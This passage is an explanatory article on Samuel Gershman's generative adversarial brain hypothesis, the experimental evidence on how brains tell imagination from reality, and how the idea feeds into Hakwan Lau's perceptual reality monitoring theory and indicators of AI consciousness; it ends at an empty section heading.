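# Gershman's generative adversarial brain hypothesis and indicators of consciousness in AI

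## What Gershman proposed and how the algorithm works

Samuel Gershman, a psychologist at Harvard University, proposed the adversarial brain hypothesis in *The Generative Adversarial Brain* (2019) to explain how brains learn to perceive. It borrows from generative adversarial networks (GANs), a machine-learning method that trains two neural networks against each other. The generator produces simulated data, and the discriminator classifies the data it receives as real or simulated. Gershman suggested that the visual system acts as the generator, that an area at the front of the brain acts as the discriminator, and that people consciously see whatever the discriminator classifies as real.

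The hypothesis has since entered the debate about consciousness in AI indirectly. The neuroscientist Hakwan Lau pointed to it as a possible mechanism for his theory of consciousness. In 2023 Patrick Butlin and colleagues used Lau's theory, among others, to draw up a list of properties that count as evidence that an AI system is conscious. Gershman's proposal describes one way to build a system with the properties drawn from Lau's theory.

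### The wallpaper puzzle

Human vision is sharp only in a small central patch, about twice the size of a thumbnail held at arm's length. In the blind spot, where the optic nerve meets the retina, the eye detects nothing. Yet the whole scene looks detailed, with no hole in it. The usual explanation is that percepts are beliefs about the world, which the brain infers from incomplete evidence. Gershman sees much merit in this explanation but thinks it leaves something out, which he illustrates with an example from the neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran and the philosopher William Hirstein.

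A person looking at a papered bathroom wall seems to see the wallpaper at the edge of their vision in full detail, although the eye registers little of its pattern. They also infer that the wallpaper continues behind their head, but they don't seem to see it there, even though they may be quite certain of it. Both are inferences, and the person can be confident of both, so strength of belief can't explain why only one of them feels real.

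Gershman finds two older answers unsatisfying. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had argued that the brain labels the missing parts of a scene, as in a paint-by-numbers kit, rather than painting them in. Early visual areas do interpolate, so Dennett was wrong about the physiology, but the larger problem is that neither filling in the missing parts nor labeling them would explain why the result feels real. Alva Noë and colleagues had argued that people do not experience detail at the edge of vision and only know that they could look and find it. Gershman replies that this contradicts what people notice in their own experience. He adds that it fits badly with experiments in which people are overconfident about how much they see in the periphery, because knowing that they could look gives them no reason to overrate what they see now.

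### Explicit and implicit models

The proposed solution starts from the idea of a generative model, which is a recipe for producing data. The recipe first draws a latent variable z, a hidden cause such as the identity of an object, from a prior P(z) that gives the probability of each cause. It then draws data x, such as an image on the retina, from P(x|z), the probability of the data given that cause. Perception has to run the recipe backwards, from the data to the cause, and Bayes' rule gives the correct way to do it:

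P(z|x) = P(x|z) P(z) / Σ P(x|z′) P(z′)

The sum runs over every cause z′ that could have produced the data. Something as complex as a visual scene has far too many possible causes to add up, so if the brain does this inference, it must approximate. The two established families of approximation are Monte Carlo methods, which draw many random samples, and variational methods, which fit a simpler distribution to the true one. Both usually need an explicit model, one that can compute P(x|z) for any x. An implicit model can only produce samples. Gershman's example is the drift-diffusion model of decision-making, which is easy to simulate but has no known tractable formula for the probability of its outputs.

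There is some reason to think a brain's model would be implicit. Benjamin and Kording (2023), in *A role for cortical interneurons as adversarial discriminators*, point out that neurons within one layer of cortex connect to one another, so their activities are correlated even given the activity of the previous layer. That makes the probability of any whole pattern of activity very hard to compute. Many older theories of sensory learning avoid this difficulty by leaving out those connections, but an adversarial method can include them because it needs only samples.

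### From GANs to adversarially learned inference

In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced the method and compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to police. The generator turns random noise into a sample, such as an image. The discriminator receives a mix of real and generated images and estimates the probability that each is real. Training alternates between adjusting the discriminator to label images more accurately and adjusting the generator so that the discriminator mislabels its images more often. Neither step requires calculating the probability that the generator would produce a given image.

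The balance between the two networks is easily upset. If the generator trains too long without updates to the discriminator, it can end up producing only a narrow range of outputs that the discriminator happens to accept as real.

A GAN of this kind can simulate but it can't perceive, because it has no route from an image back to the latent variable behind it. Dumoulin, Belghazi and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarially Learned Inference*, added one, and theirs is the version that Gershman maps onto the brain. (Jeff Donahue and colleagues arrived at the same design independently and called it BiGAN.) The generator now has two parts, and a round of learning goes like this:

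1. The feedforward part takes a real image x and samples a guess about its cause from G(z|x). The result is a pair made of a real image and an inferred cause.
2. The feedback part takes a cause z, drawn from the prior P(z), and samples an image from G(x|z). The result is a pair made of a simulated image and a sampled cause.
3. The discriminator receives pairs of both kinds and gives each a number D(x, z) between 0 and 1, its probability that the pair came from the feedforward route.
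4. Learning adjusts the discriminator to raise D on feedforward pairs and lower it on feedback pairs.
5. Learning adjusts both parts of the generator in the opposite direction.

The system learns to perceive because the discriminator receives pairs. Suppose the feedback part produced flawless pictures of cats and dogs, but the feedforward part inferred "cat" from every photograph of a dog. Images alone could not reveal the mistake to the discriminator. In the pairs, however, dog pictures are coupled with "cat" on one route and never on the other, and that difference becomes the signal that corrects the mistake.

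It also means that neither kind of pair is wholly real. A feedforward pair, for example, contains real data and a guess. The discriminator classifies each pair by the route that produced it, which is what "real or imagined" means in this algorithm.

Two distributions describe the game. The perception route produces pairs with probability q(x, z) = P(x) G(z|x), and the simulation route produces them with probability p(x, z) = P(z) G(x|z). The objective is:

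min over G, max over D:  V = E_q log D(x, z) + E_p log(1 − D(x, z))

E_q is the average over pairs from the perception route, and E_p is the average over pairs from the simulation route. V is high when D is near 1 on perceived pairs and near 0 on simulated ones. Training the discriminator raises V, and training the generator lowers it.

Gershman describes the discriminator's output as the probability that a pair came from a distribution P rather than from the generator's distribution G, but then writes the best possible discriminator as G/(G + P), which appears inverted. The formula is correct if its G stands for the perception route and its P for the simulation route. Dumoulin and colleagues avoid the problem by using the letters q and p.

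### The best possible discriminator

Hold the generator fixed and ask what the discriminator should output for one particular pair. That pair adds q log D + p log(1 − D) to the objective, where q and p are its probabilities on the two routes. Setting the derivative with respect to D to zero gives q/D = p/(1 − D), and so

D* = q / (q + p)

The expression is concave in D, so this is a maximum. A discriminator that can choose its output separately for each pair will follow the formula for every pair. When the two routes supply equal numbers of pairs, the formula gives how often a pair comes from perception divided by how often it comes from either route.

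Imagine a world with only two possible pairs, a patterned image coupled with the cause "wallpaper" and a blank image coupled with "bare wall". Perception yields the wallpaper pair 80% of the time. The generator has learned poorly and simulates each pair half the time. (The training procedure of Dumoulin and colleagues needs continuous variables, but the formula for D* holds here too.)

| Pair | q (perception) | p (simulation) | D* | D* once p = q |
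|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterned image, "wallpaper" | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.5 |
| Blank image, "bare wall" | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.5 |

The discriminator rates wallpaper as more likely perceived and bare walls as more likely simulated, because the generator simulates too little wallpaper. With equal numbers of pairs from each route, its yes-or-no answers would be right 65% of the time.

The generator's score depends on how far apart q and p are. With the best discriminator, the objective equals −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions. Goodfellow and colleagues proved this for plain GANs, and Dumoulin and colleagues extended the result to pairs. The divergence is the mean of two expected log ratios, which measure how far q and p each lie from their average. Here the average is (0.65, 0.35) and the expected log ratios are 0.054 and 0.047, so the divergence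 is about 0.05 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and about 0.69 for distributions with no overlap, so even this crude generator is fairly close.

Lowering the objective narrows the gap between p and q. When the generator simulates wallpaper 80% of the time, p equals q, the divergence is zero, and D* is 0.5 for both pairs. Learning has then fully succeeded, because the simulated images have the same statistics as real ones and the feedforward part infers causes exactly according to Bayes' rule under the learned model.

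Gershman likes that the method works with implicit models, which can be more complex and so produce better simulations. He also likes that inference is fast, because it takes only one pass through a trained feedforward network. He concedes in a footnote that this speed is not unique to adversarial methods, since variational methods can train such a network too. *A Chronological Survey of Theoretical Advancements in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2023) describes adversarially learned inference as superseded by a variant, ALICE, which CycleGAN then improved on.

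### Experience as endorsed content

Gershman extends this theory of learning to experience, suggesting that subjective perceptual experience corresponds to the content that the discriminator has classified as real. If experience works this way, it would explain the wallpaper puzzle. The generator's simulations of the edge of the visual field are highly convincing, so the discriminator classifies them as real and the person seems to see detail there. Its simulations of what lies behind the head are not convincing, so the person merely believes that the wallpaper is there.

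This is the right kind of answer because it relies on a quantity other than strength of belief. P(z|x) measures how probable a cause z is given the data x, while D* measures how typical a pair of x and z is of perception rather than simulation, and one can be high while the other is low.

The algorithm does not explain why one simulation convinces and the other fails, and Gershman asserts the contrast without deriving it. Deriving it from the formula seems to require a generator that has learned some of its task very well but still produces things that perception never does. The eyes never receive an image from behind the head, so q is zero for any such pair, and D* is zero whenever the generator simulates one. But a fully trained generator would not simulate such pairs.

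Gershman contrasts his hypothesis with an account from Anil Seth and colleagues, in which the sense of reality comes from sensorimotor contingency, the way sensory input changes as the body moves. People who cannot move their eyes can still tell real stimuli from imagined ones, so on the adversarial view sensorimotor contingency is at most one cue among several. His hypothesis is closer to higher-order theories of consciousness, such as Lau's, which hold that a mental state is conscious when another state represents it in the right way.

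### The discriminator at chance

The theory of learning is in tension with the theory of experience, which relies on the discriminator to tell perception from imagination. As the generator improves, the discriminator's output becomes less informative. Learning succeeds when D* is 0.5 everywhere, and at that point the discriminator can't tell the two apart.

Even before that point, the discriminator's score is a limited guide to which route produced a pair. The score depends only on the pair itself, so identical pairs get the same score whichever route produced them. In the example above, a real bare wall scores 0.29, the same as an imagined one.

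This follows from the formula. Gershman notes in one sentence that a perfect generator leaves the discriminator "at chance", but does not discuss how that would affect the ability to tell reality from imagination. *Beyond the reducing valve*, a later theory of hallucinations that adds a third network to Gershman's two, comes close to the issue when it observes that the discriminator reaches the limits of its capacity once training converges. It still relies on the discriminator to monitor reality, treating content as real if it scores above a threshold. At exactly chance, every pair scores 0.5, so any threshold would either accept everything or reject everything.

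*Sharing the World*, an article on the social side of consciousness, suggests something closer to a reply. It interprets the discriminator's failure as a sign that the generator's representations are accurate enough to deserve certification as real. That might explain why perception feels trustworthy, but a sufficiently accurate daydream would be certified too, so this interpretation doesn't distinguish seeing from imagining.

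Another option is to drop the link to experience. Benjamin and Kording keep the adversarial theory of learning but use the discriminator only for learning. In their version, learning aims at a state in which no discriminator could tell the two kinds of activity apart, and they predict that sleeping and waking activity should match in adult animals. They don't use the discriminator's output to explain conscious experience, so it isn't a problem for their theory if the discriminator's accuracy falls to chance.

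A defender of the full hypothesis could plausibly say that real brains never reach the optimum. Gershman notes in footnotes that the two routes will agree only at the optimum and may disagree in practice, since separate networks implement them. Benjamin and Kording stress how fragile adversarial training is. When they trained a network with internal connections on handwritten digits, it generated realistic digits, but when it had to reconstruct a digit it had been shown, it often produced a different one. So some gap between q and p would probably remain, and the discriminator could use it. But then the ability to tell reality from imagination would be a by-product of incomplete learning and should fade as a brain's model of the world improves, which Gershman does not predict.

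Another solution is to give the discriminator information beyond the pair, such as whether the input shifts when the eyes move. That would let it do better than chance even with a perfect generator. But if eye movements revealed the route with certainty, the discriminator could ignore the image and its cause, and the generator could no longer use the discriminator's output to improve either of them. Dumoulin and colleagues describe a milder case, in which a discriminator that gets too far ahead leaves the generator with almost no gradient to learn from. The discriminator therefore has to be fallible to train the generator well, which makes it a worse monitor of reality.

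To learn, the discriminator needs a signal that labels each pair as perceived or simulated. Deperrois, Petrovici and colleagues (2022) are unusually explicit about the source of this signal in *Learning cortical representations through perturbed and adversarial dreaming*. They simulated a simplified visual cortex that learns from small photographs while "awake" and generates its own images while "dreaming", and they postulated a "conductor" that supplies the labels "external" and "internal" according to the brain's state. Over 50 passes through the training images, the dreams became measurably more like real input.

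Their discriminator, which judges images rather than pairs, kept a nonzero error to the end. Deperrois and colleagues attribute this to a balance between discriminator and generator. The error does not show that the discriminator could still tell dreams from input, because guessing at chance also produces a nonzero error, about 0.69 for each of the two terms. The conductor's label, however, is correct throughout. Deperrois and colleagues speculate that lucid dreamers, who know that they are dreaming, have conscious access to this "internal" label. If the brain has such a signal, it might be a better basis for the sense of reality than the discriminator that learns from it.

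### A speculative paper

*Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence* published the paper as a "Hypothesis and Theory" article, and Gershman calls its treatment of psychology and neuroscience "a rampantly speculative discussion". He acknowledges that it contains no new algorithm. It reports no simulations or experiments, and its support comes from studies that other people ran for other purposes. Gershman leaves open which learning rules could optimise the adversarial objective with real neurons.

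One prediction of the hypothesis is that damage to the discriminator should distort learning, because the brain would then treat imagined stimuli as data. Gershman proposes to test this on people with prefrontal damage or schizophrenia. In *Probabilistic Perspectives on Brain (Dys)function*, Parr, Marković and colleagues (2021), who edited the collection in which Gershman's paper appeared, placed the paper among the more conceptual contributions and called it "an interesting novel perspective".

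## Evidence that the brain has such a discriminator

Gershman proposes that the brain has a mechanism for telling perception from imagination, and that this mechanism also trains the generator. The first claim could be true without the second, because a brain might check what is real without using the result to improve its simulations. Nearly all the experimental evidence concerns the first claim.

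### Gershman's own evidence

In 1910 the psychologist Mary Cheves West Perky asked people to imagine objects at a spot on a wall while she secretly projected faint images of the same objects there. All of them mistook the projections for their own imagery. Gershman cites this "Perky effect" as the most famous example of people misjudging whether an image is real. Later results were mixed, however. In 1970 Segal and Fusella found that imagining made people worse at detecting faint signals, particularly when both involved the same sense, but in 1983 Farah and Smith found that it could help. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is It Real or Imagined?* (2023), some attempts to replicate Perky's result failed, and some used repeated trials, which let participants guess the purpose of the experiment.

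Perky's participants mistook something real for imagination. To explain the wallpaper puzzle, Gershman's discriminator would have to make the opposite mistake and take simulated wallpaper at the edge of vision for real. Here Gershman relies on evidence that people are overconfident about their peripheral vision, an effect known as subjective inflation. His source is a 2018 paper by Brian Odegaard and colleagues, whose title contrasts "inflation" with "filling-in". The distinction matters because people could be overconfident without simulating any detail, if they judged the periphery by too lenient a standard.

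Gershman's evidence comes mostly from studies of memory. In a typical experiment, people see some pictures, imagine others, and later have to say which they saw. They seem to rely on cues such as the amount of perceptual detail in the memory and any trace of the effort of imagining. Gershman assigns the discriminator's role to the median anterior prefrontal cortex, behind the middle of the forehead. Differences in the region's anatomy correlate with how well people do on these tasks. People with schizophrenia and healthy people prone to psychosis-like traits show less activity there during the tasks.

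The evidence for this location is weaker than a list of studies suggests. Lavallé, Brunelin and colleagues (2023), in *The neural signature of reality‐monitoring*, pooled nine brain-imaging studies with 172 healthy participants. They found a cluster in the right anterior medial prefrontal cortex, but only without correcting for multiple comparisons, and few regions anywhere in the brain survived correction. They also warn that most earlier studies examined only a region chosen in advance. However, they cite an experiment in which stimulating the medial prefrontal cortex improved reality monitoring, which suggests a causal role.

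One study that Gershman cites for the prefrontal region also implicates visual areas. In *Neural Processes Underlying Memory Attribution on a Reality-Monitoring Task*, Kensinger and Schacter (2006) scanned 16 people as they recalled whether a photo had followed each word on a list. Activity in visual areas, including the fusiform gyrus on the underside of the brain, was associated with believing there had been a photo, whether or not the belief was correct.

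This evidence supports the monitoring claim for memories. But Gershman's discriminator judges perception as it happens, and the memory studies don't show that its judgments change the visual system.

### A grating hidden in noise

In *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination* (2023), Nadine Dijkstra and Stephen Fleming, neuroscientists at University College London, designed a version of Perky's experiment that tests each person only once. They asked people online to imagine a tilted grating, a pattern of parallel stripes, while watching flickering noise. After each of ten trials, participants rated the vividness of their imagery from 1 to 5. On the tenth trial, a real grating slowly faded in until it was barely detectable, with either the same tilt as the imagined one or the perpendicular tilt. Participants then had to say whether a real grating had been on the screen.

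Dijkstra and Fleming compared three models of how people might decide:

| Model | Effect of imagining the same grating | Vividness when people judge it real |
|---|---|---|
| Separate signals | None | No difference |
| Imagery suppresses matching input, as in Perky | Fewer "real" judgments | Lower |
| Imagery and input add together | More "real" judgments | Higher |
| Observed, 272 people | 41% "real", against 25% for the perpendicular grating | 3.12, against 2.16 when judged imagined |

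The results fit the third model. In this model the strength of an experience is V + αX, where V is the imagined signal, X is the signal from the eyes and α is a weight. A person judges the experience real if its strength exceeds a fixed "reality threshold". Signals for perpendicular gratings don't add up in this way, so imagining a grating perpendicular to the one shown doesn't strengthen the experience.

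People might have mistakenly rated the vividness of the real grating instead of their imagery, so Dijkstra and Fleming repeated the experiment on 339 people with no grating at all. Those who wrongly reported a grating had again experienced more vivid imagery than those who did not (2.8 against 2.29). They mistook a simulation for something real, which is the kind of mistake at issue in the wallpaper puzzle.

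The model reproduces the direction of these effects better than their size. In its published settings, average imagery is exactly at the threshold, so about half the people in the second experiment should have reported a grating, but only about 12% did.

The result is also the opposite of Perky's, since imagining a grating made people more likely to call it real. Dijkstra and Fleming suggest that her finding may have been a fluke of a small sample, but they are more interested in the possibility that the threshold depends on context. Few people in 1910 would have expected a hidden projector, so imagination was the only explanation available to Perky's participants.

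### Does a reality threshold need adversarial training?

The model compares one number with a fixed cutoff, and no part of it learns. It would work equally well whether evolution set the cutoff or people adjusted it from experience.

The data don't rule out a trained discriminator either, because one could learn to behave like a threshold. Suppose that imagined signals have an average strength of 1 and perceived signals an average of 3, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and equally common. The best discriminator is then D* = 1/(1 + e^(−2(s − 2))), where s is the strength. Its output is 0.12 at strength 1, 0.5 at 2 and 0.88 at 3, so classifying signals as perceived when the output is above 0.5 is equivalent to using a strength threshold of 2.

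The two accounts differ on how imagery should change with learning. Under adversarial training, the generator would learn to make its simulations stronger, because the discriminator can detect weak ones, and would stop only when imagery was as strong as perception. But adults' imagery is generally much weaker than their perception. One reason, according to Dijkstra and Fleming, is that imagery runs through the visual system in reverse and doesn't activate excitatory neurons in the middle layer of the primary visual cortex. If learning can't remove that difference, the discriminator has a lasting cue, and its accuracy need not fall to chance. A discriminator that can rely on strength alone, though, would have less use for other cues, so the generator would learn little from it about what the world looks like.

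### Confidence

If the brain had a second, better-informed check on what is real, it might show in people's confidence. In *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality*, Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming (2024) asked 102 people, and then another 111, to detect faint gratings over many trials. While doing so, the participants imagined the same grating, a perpendicular one, or nothing. They rated their confidence after each answer.

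Imagining the same grating they were trying to detect made participants more likely to say "yes" without making them better at detection. Participants who knew about this bias should have been less confident in a "yes" given while imagining. In both groups, however, confidence shifted along with the bias, which the researchers take as a lack of insight. Simpler tests of the confidence ratings were less clear, with a significant effect only in the second group. When asked afterwards, the second group correctly said that imagining the same grating had made them more likely to report one, but how strongly they believed this was not significantly related to how much it had biased them.

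The participants knew from the instructions which grating they were imagining. A discriminator with access to that knowledge could have discounted the imagined signal, but it did not, at least on this task. This counts against defending the adversarial hypothesis by assuming that the discriminator has extra information about where a signal came from.

### The search for a reality signal

Dijkstra, von Rein, Kok and colleagues (2025) then looked for the threshold in the brain. In *A neural basis for distinguishing imagination from reality*, they scanned people's brains during a similar task. Activity in the fusiform gyrus reflected the combined strength of imagery and perception, and its trial-to-trial fluctuations predicted when people would confuse the two. The fusiform gyrus interacted with a frontal network that encoded the yes-or-no judgment. Scientific American's *How the Brain Tells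 Imagination from Reality* describes the anterior insula, a region folded beneath the brain's surface, as the part that seems to apply the threshold.

This is the best evidence so far for the monitoring claim in live perception. The division of labour resembles the one Gershman proposed, in that a visual area supplies a signal that other regions evaluate. *Perceptual metacognition beyond confidence* (Nakamura and Lau, 2025), a commentary on the study, also describes higher brain regions as monitoring the fusiform signals. But the anterior insula is not the region Gershman proposed, and the finding is a correlation. Dijkstra told Scientific American that her group plans to stimulate the fusiform gyrus to test whether this makes things seem more or less real.

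It's also unclear whether the brain has a dedicated signal for reality or just uses vividness. In a conference abstract, *How does your brain know what's real?*, Ekhlasi, Olsson and colleagues (2026) analysed two public datasets from people who had seen and imagined objects. They looked for areas whose activity differed between seeing and imagining, regardless of the object, and found candidates in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, the dorsal parietal cortex and the left ventral occipital cortex. They haven't yet tested whether these areas carry information about reality beyond vividness. If these areas do, the brain's monitor would look more like Gershman's discriminator, which can use any feature that separates the two sources.

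### What monitoring is for

In Gershman's theory, the discriminator's purpose is to train the generator. Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026) propose a different purpose in *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?*. Someone who imagines turning a couch to see whether it will fit through a door needs to use what their perceptual system has learned about how objects move, without believing that the couch has actually moved.

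A separate system for imagination would avoid confusion, but it would have to duplicate all that perceptual knowledge, which would take a lot of resources. Copying only the representations needed for a given task would take fewer resources but wouldn't work, because the learned connections between them would be missing. Dijkstra and colleagues compare this to photographing the screen of a video game, which preserves the state of the game but can't show what happens next. Reusing the perceptual system solves both problems, but the brain then needs monitoring because the same activity can come from the eyes or from imagination.

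No single cue seems to be enough to distinguish imagination from perception. Imagination often leaves out sensory detail, but some tasks require that detail, such as working out which foods resemble one that made you ill. Deliberate control is another possible sign of imagination, but mental images sometimes arise involuntarily, and people also deliberately direct their attention to real things. Dijkstra and colleagues conclude that the brain needs a flexible process that combines such cues into a judgment.

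That process could be a discriminator in Gershman's sense. But by the same argument, a brain would need reality monitoring even if its generative model never learned from the result, so finding such a process is only weak evidence for adversarial training.

### Interneurons as discriminators

Benjamin and Kording make the most detailed case for the training claim, but they place the discriminator elsewhere. They propose that some interneurons, cells that connect only to their neighbours, act as many small discriminators throughout the sensory cortex. Each learns to tell whether the activity around it comes from the senses or from the brain itself, as in dreaming.

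This proposal supplies part of the learning rule that Gershman left open. Suppose an interneuron's firing rate is D = σ(Wx), where x is the activity of its neighbours, W is the strength of its incoming connections and σ is an increasing function. The change in W that raises D fastest is proportional to x multiplied by σ′(Wx). This rule is called Hebbian because it combines the activity of the sending cells with a term for the receiving cell. The interneuron should follow the rule during waking, so that it fires more for waking patterns, and reverse it during dreaming. Its influence on learning in neighbouring cells must also change sign between the two states.

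It is still an open question how those neighbours determine which of their own connections to change. Benjamin and Kording list several possibilities. They use backpropagation, the standard method for training artificial networks, in their simulations, but do not claim that brains use it.

They first tried the idea on a tiny circuit. A teacher cell drove cells B and C, and cell A had to learn to make B and C behave in the same way. Because B also connected to C, a rule that predicted each cell separately failed, but a discriminator that received the activity of all three cells succeeded.

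They then trained a larger network on handwritten digits and counted how often particular patterns appeared across 32 of its units in "wake" and "sleep". The wake and sleep frequencies matched far better than in a network trained by a standard method that ignored the connections within each layer. The network often reconstructed the wrong digit, but this was largely fixed in a variant that also alternated rapidly between an input and its own reconstruction of it, as a brain might do within each cycle of an oscillation.

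Scale is a serious problem because applications of this kind of adversarial inference have handled at most tens of thousands of units, orders of magnitude fewer than the neurons in the sensory cortex. Benjamin and Kording prefer local discriminators for this reason, and it also counts against a single prefrontal discriminator that would have to judge the whole visual system.

The biological evidence is suggestive at best. Interneurons that produce the hormone somatostatin can control learning in nearby cells. Acetylcholine, a chemical that helps regulate sleep and dreaming, acts on these interneurons, and blocking that effect impairs learning in the cortex. Connections across the cortex also tend to strengthen during waking and weaken during sleep. But Benjamin and Kording know of no evidence that any particular type of interneuron reverses its learning rule.

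One proposed test starts by recording the same neurons over several days to check whether waking and sleeping activity match. Researchers could then silence some of the activity during sleep and see whether waking activity shifts to match over several nights. A positive result would support a family of theories, including the older Wake/Sleep algorithm, which has no discriminator. To single out the adversarial version, researchers would also need to find a cell type whose connections strengthen during waking and weaken during sleep. Blocking those changes in that cell type alone should then stop the shift in waking activity.

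### Delusions and hallucinations

Gershman also uses the hypothesis to explain delusions. A faulty generator produces odd content, and a faulty discriminator accepts it as real.

This resembles the two-factor theory of Max Coltheart and colleagues, in which a delusion requires both abnormal data and a failure to evaluate them properly. In the Capgras delusion, for example, people believe that impostors have replaced their relatives, perhaps because familiar faces no longer produce the usual bodily response. Some people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex also lack that response but develop no delusion, so a second fault seems necessary. Gershman criticizes the theory for not explaining where the abnormal data come from. He also repeats an objection from Ryan McKay, who asks why patients would accept the abnormal data but not the later evidence against their belief.

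The rival prediction-error account attributes delusions to a single fault. The brain revises its beliefs when observations differ from its expectations. If the signal for that difference is noisy, the brain may adopt strange beliefs to explain the noise. Gershman doubts that noise could produce anything as dramatic and specific as the Capgras delusion. He cites perceptual tests that found no more internal noise in people with schizophrenia than in others. He adds that studies have linked autism to higher noise but not reliably to delusions, although he acknowledges some dispute about this.

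Gershman's alternative only partly fills the gap he identifies. A fault in the generator would explain where odd content arises but wouldn't predict which content. Another difficulty comes from the formula for the best discriminator, D* = q/(q + p), where q and p are the probabilities of a pair of data and inferred cause under perception and simulation. A person with the Capgras delusion sees a real face and infers the cause "impostor". If perception now produces this pair often and simulation rarely does, D* is high. A healthy discriminator that kept learning would therefore classify the pair as real, and the second fault, in the discriminator, wouldn't be needed to explain the delusion. The account suits hallucinations better. In a hallucination, the data are simulated too, so q is close to zero for odd content, and only a faulty discriminator would accept it as real.

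Keisuke Suzuki's *Beyond the reducing valve* focuses on hallucinations and separates them by cause. Its theory adds a classifier, which recognises what is in an image, to the generator and discriminator. In this theory, psychedelic drugs weaken the generator's preference for natural-looking images, which exposes the classifier's internal features as geometric patterns. In Parkinson's disease and dementia with Lewy bodies, the generator still produces realistic images, but of the wrong things, such as people who aren't there. In schizophrenia, the discriminator's threshold is too low, so the brain attributes what it generates to the outside world. Unlike Gershman's account of delusions, this explanation doesn't require more than one fault.

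Suzuki and colleagues earlier generated images that resembled patients' descriptions of their hallucinations, which supports the theory's claims about the classifier and generator. Those simulations used a discriminator only to train the generator, so they don't test the idea of a lowered threshold. Suzuki acknowledges that researchers disagree about the generator's role in schizophrenia, with some blaming expectations that are too strong and others blaming ones that are too weak.

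Some independent evidence supports the idea that people can mistake the source of what they perceive. Scientific American describes a 2016 experiment in which healthy people listened for sentences in noise while silently saying the same words to themselves. Those prone to hallucinations were more likely to report a voice, whether or not there was one. Either a lower threshold for reporting a voice or stronger inner speech could produce this result, and neither requires adversarial learning.

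### Gershman's predictions

Gershman's most distinctive prediction is that an impaired discriminator should distort learning. The generator should come to produce unrealistic samples, which might show up in how people with prefrontal damage or schizophrenia learn statistical patterns. The schizophrenia scans he cites and the experiments by Dijkstra's group measured judgments about what is real, so they do not test this prediction. A general learning deficit in these patients would not confirm it, since the deficit could have many causes. Errors that shifted towards whatever the patients had been imagining would be stronger evidence.

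Healthy people learn from imagination. Gershman cites a 2009 experiment by Tartaglia and colleagues in which practising a visual task purely in the mind improved perception. He doesn't claim this proves the brain has a discriminator, because imagined examples can also help a learner simply by adding to its training data.

Gershman also predicts that artificial networks trained on natural images could identify which pictures people are most likely to misremember as real or imagined, and which will produce illusions in peripheral vision. Suzuki has designed a related experiment in which researchers would vary a network's settings and people would judge whether its images were real or generated. But this experiment uses networks only to make the images, and it uses differences between people as a proxy for the discriminator's threshold.

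Benjamin and Kording suggest the most direct test of the training claim, which is to alter the activity of the prefrontal cells that project to other areas. If Gershman is right about where the discriminator is, this should change how the visual cortex learns, in opposite directions during waking and dreaming.

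## How the discriminator became part of a theory of consciousness

According to Hakwan Lau's perceptual reality monitoring theory (PRM), a perceptual state is conscious when a monitoring mechanism marks it as a reliable reflection of the world. PRM and Gershman's hypothesis developed side by side and influenced each other. Gershman cites Lau's 2019 preprint, *Consciousness, metacognition, & perceptual reality monitoring*. In *The perceptual reality monitoring theory*, the philosopher Matthias Michel cites Gershman's paper and explains that the name "discriminator" comes from the GANs that inspired PRM. Kawato and Cortese (2021), in *From internal models toward metacognitive AI*, name Lau and Gershman as inspirations for their model of how the brain monitors itself.

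Lau made the comparison with GANs in a popular essay, Big Think's *The consciousness battle*. He starts from the overlap between seeing and imagining, and adds that the same neurons sometimes fire at random. The philosopher John Locke had proposed an inner sense that monitors the other senses. His critics wondered why this check would need a separate organ instead of being built into the senses themselves. Lau answers that the perceptual system has several uses, and something outside it has to determine which one is under way.

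### From a signal to a belief

PRM is a higher-order theory. A first-order representation is about something in the world, such as a red dot, while a higher-order representation is about another representation. Higher-order theorists argue that someone who is totally unaware of seeing an apple does not consciously see it, and that being aware of seeing it means representing oneself as seeing it. Lau's discriminator produces higher-order representations automatically, without introspection or reasoning.

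Michel's case for a discriminator starts with neurons that signal something that isn't there. Face-selective neurons can fire spontaneously as strongly as they do when a face appears. When people remember a set of objects through a ten-second distraction, researchers can still decode the objects from activity in visual areas. Expecting a stimulus can activate its representation before it arrives. Believing the signal would be a mistake in each case, so the brain needs a gate between perception and belief.

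Some signals never reach this gate because they are too weak or too brief. Others have no direct connection to it, such as those from the cells that carry the eye's output to the brain. For the signals that do arrive, the discriminator probably combines several cues:

- **Signal against noise.** Activity well above the usual level of noise is more likely to have an outside cause. The discriminator probably assumes a noise level, since measuring it throughout the perceptual system would be close to impossible.
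- **Voluntary control.** A signal that changes with a person's intentions is more likely to be self-generated.
- **Predictability.** Involuntary internal activity is usually less predictable than signals from outside.

Some visual illusions are consistent with this account. If a tiny projector on a contact lens keeps an image fixed on the retina, the image usually fades from view. External objects rarely move with the eyes, which could lead a discriminator to discard the signal. But the visual system might instead discard it at an earlier stage, without any higher-order representation.

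The discriminator's output includes what programmers call a pointer, a symbol that gives the address of some information without copying it. If activity at address 101 represents a red dot, the discriminator's output would amount to "101 reflects the world as it is right now" or "101 is internally generated". The representation of the red dot stays where it was, so activity in the prefrontal cortex, where Lau locates the discriminator, should reveal whether a person consciously sees something but need not reveal what they see.

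A general system for forming beliefs then follows the pointer, finds the red dot, and acquires a strong disposition to believe that a red dot is there. Contrary knowledge does not remove this disposition. In Lau's example, the audience at a magic show know that the performer is hiding somewhere, but it still looks as if the performer has vanished.

Michel illustrates the mechanism with a robot example adapted from Lau's 2022 book *In Consciousness We Trust*. The robot has colour sensors that sometimes fire because of noise, a discriminator, and a rational system for forming beliefs. If the discriminator marks noise in the red sensor as reflecting the world, the robot becomes disposed to believe that something red is present. The disposition remains even after the robot works out that nothing red is there. It could report that it knows this but still has the urge to believe otherwise. If engineers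 made the discriminator unable to detect the red sensor's signals, the robot would form no perceptual beliefs about red, although the sensor still worked.

This explains which states are conscious but not why red looks the way it does, so Lau and Michel add quality space theory, which holds that colours look different because the perceiver can tell them apart. If the robot's red and blue sensors gave nearly identical signals, the discriminator would point to the same address for both. The robot could learn that people call the surfaces "red" and "blue" and still find them the same. Michel suggests that such a robot is as good a guess as any about what a conscious artificial system would look like. The example shows how a stubborn disposition could arise, but not that the disposition comes with experience.

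### Where PRM departs from Gershman

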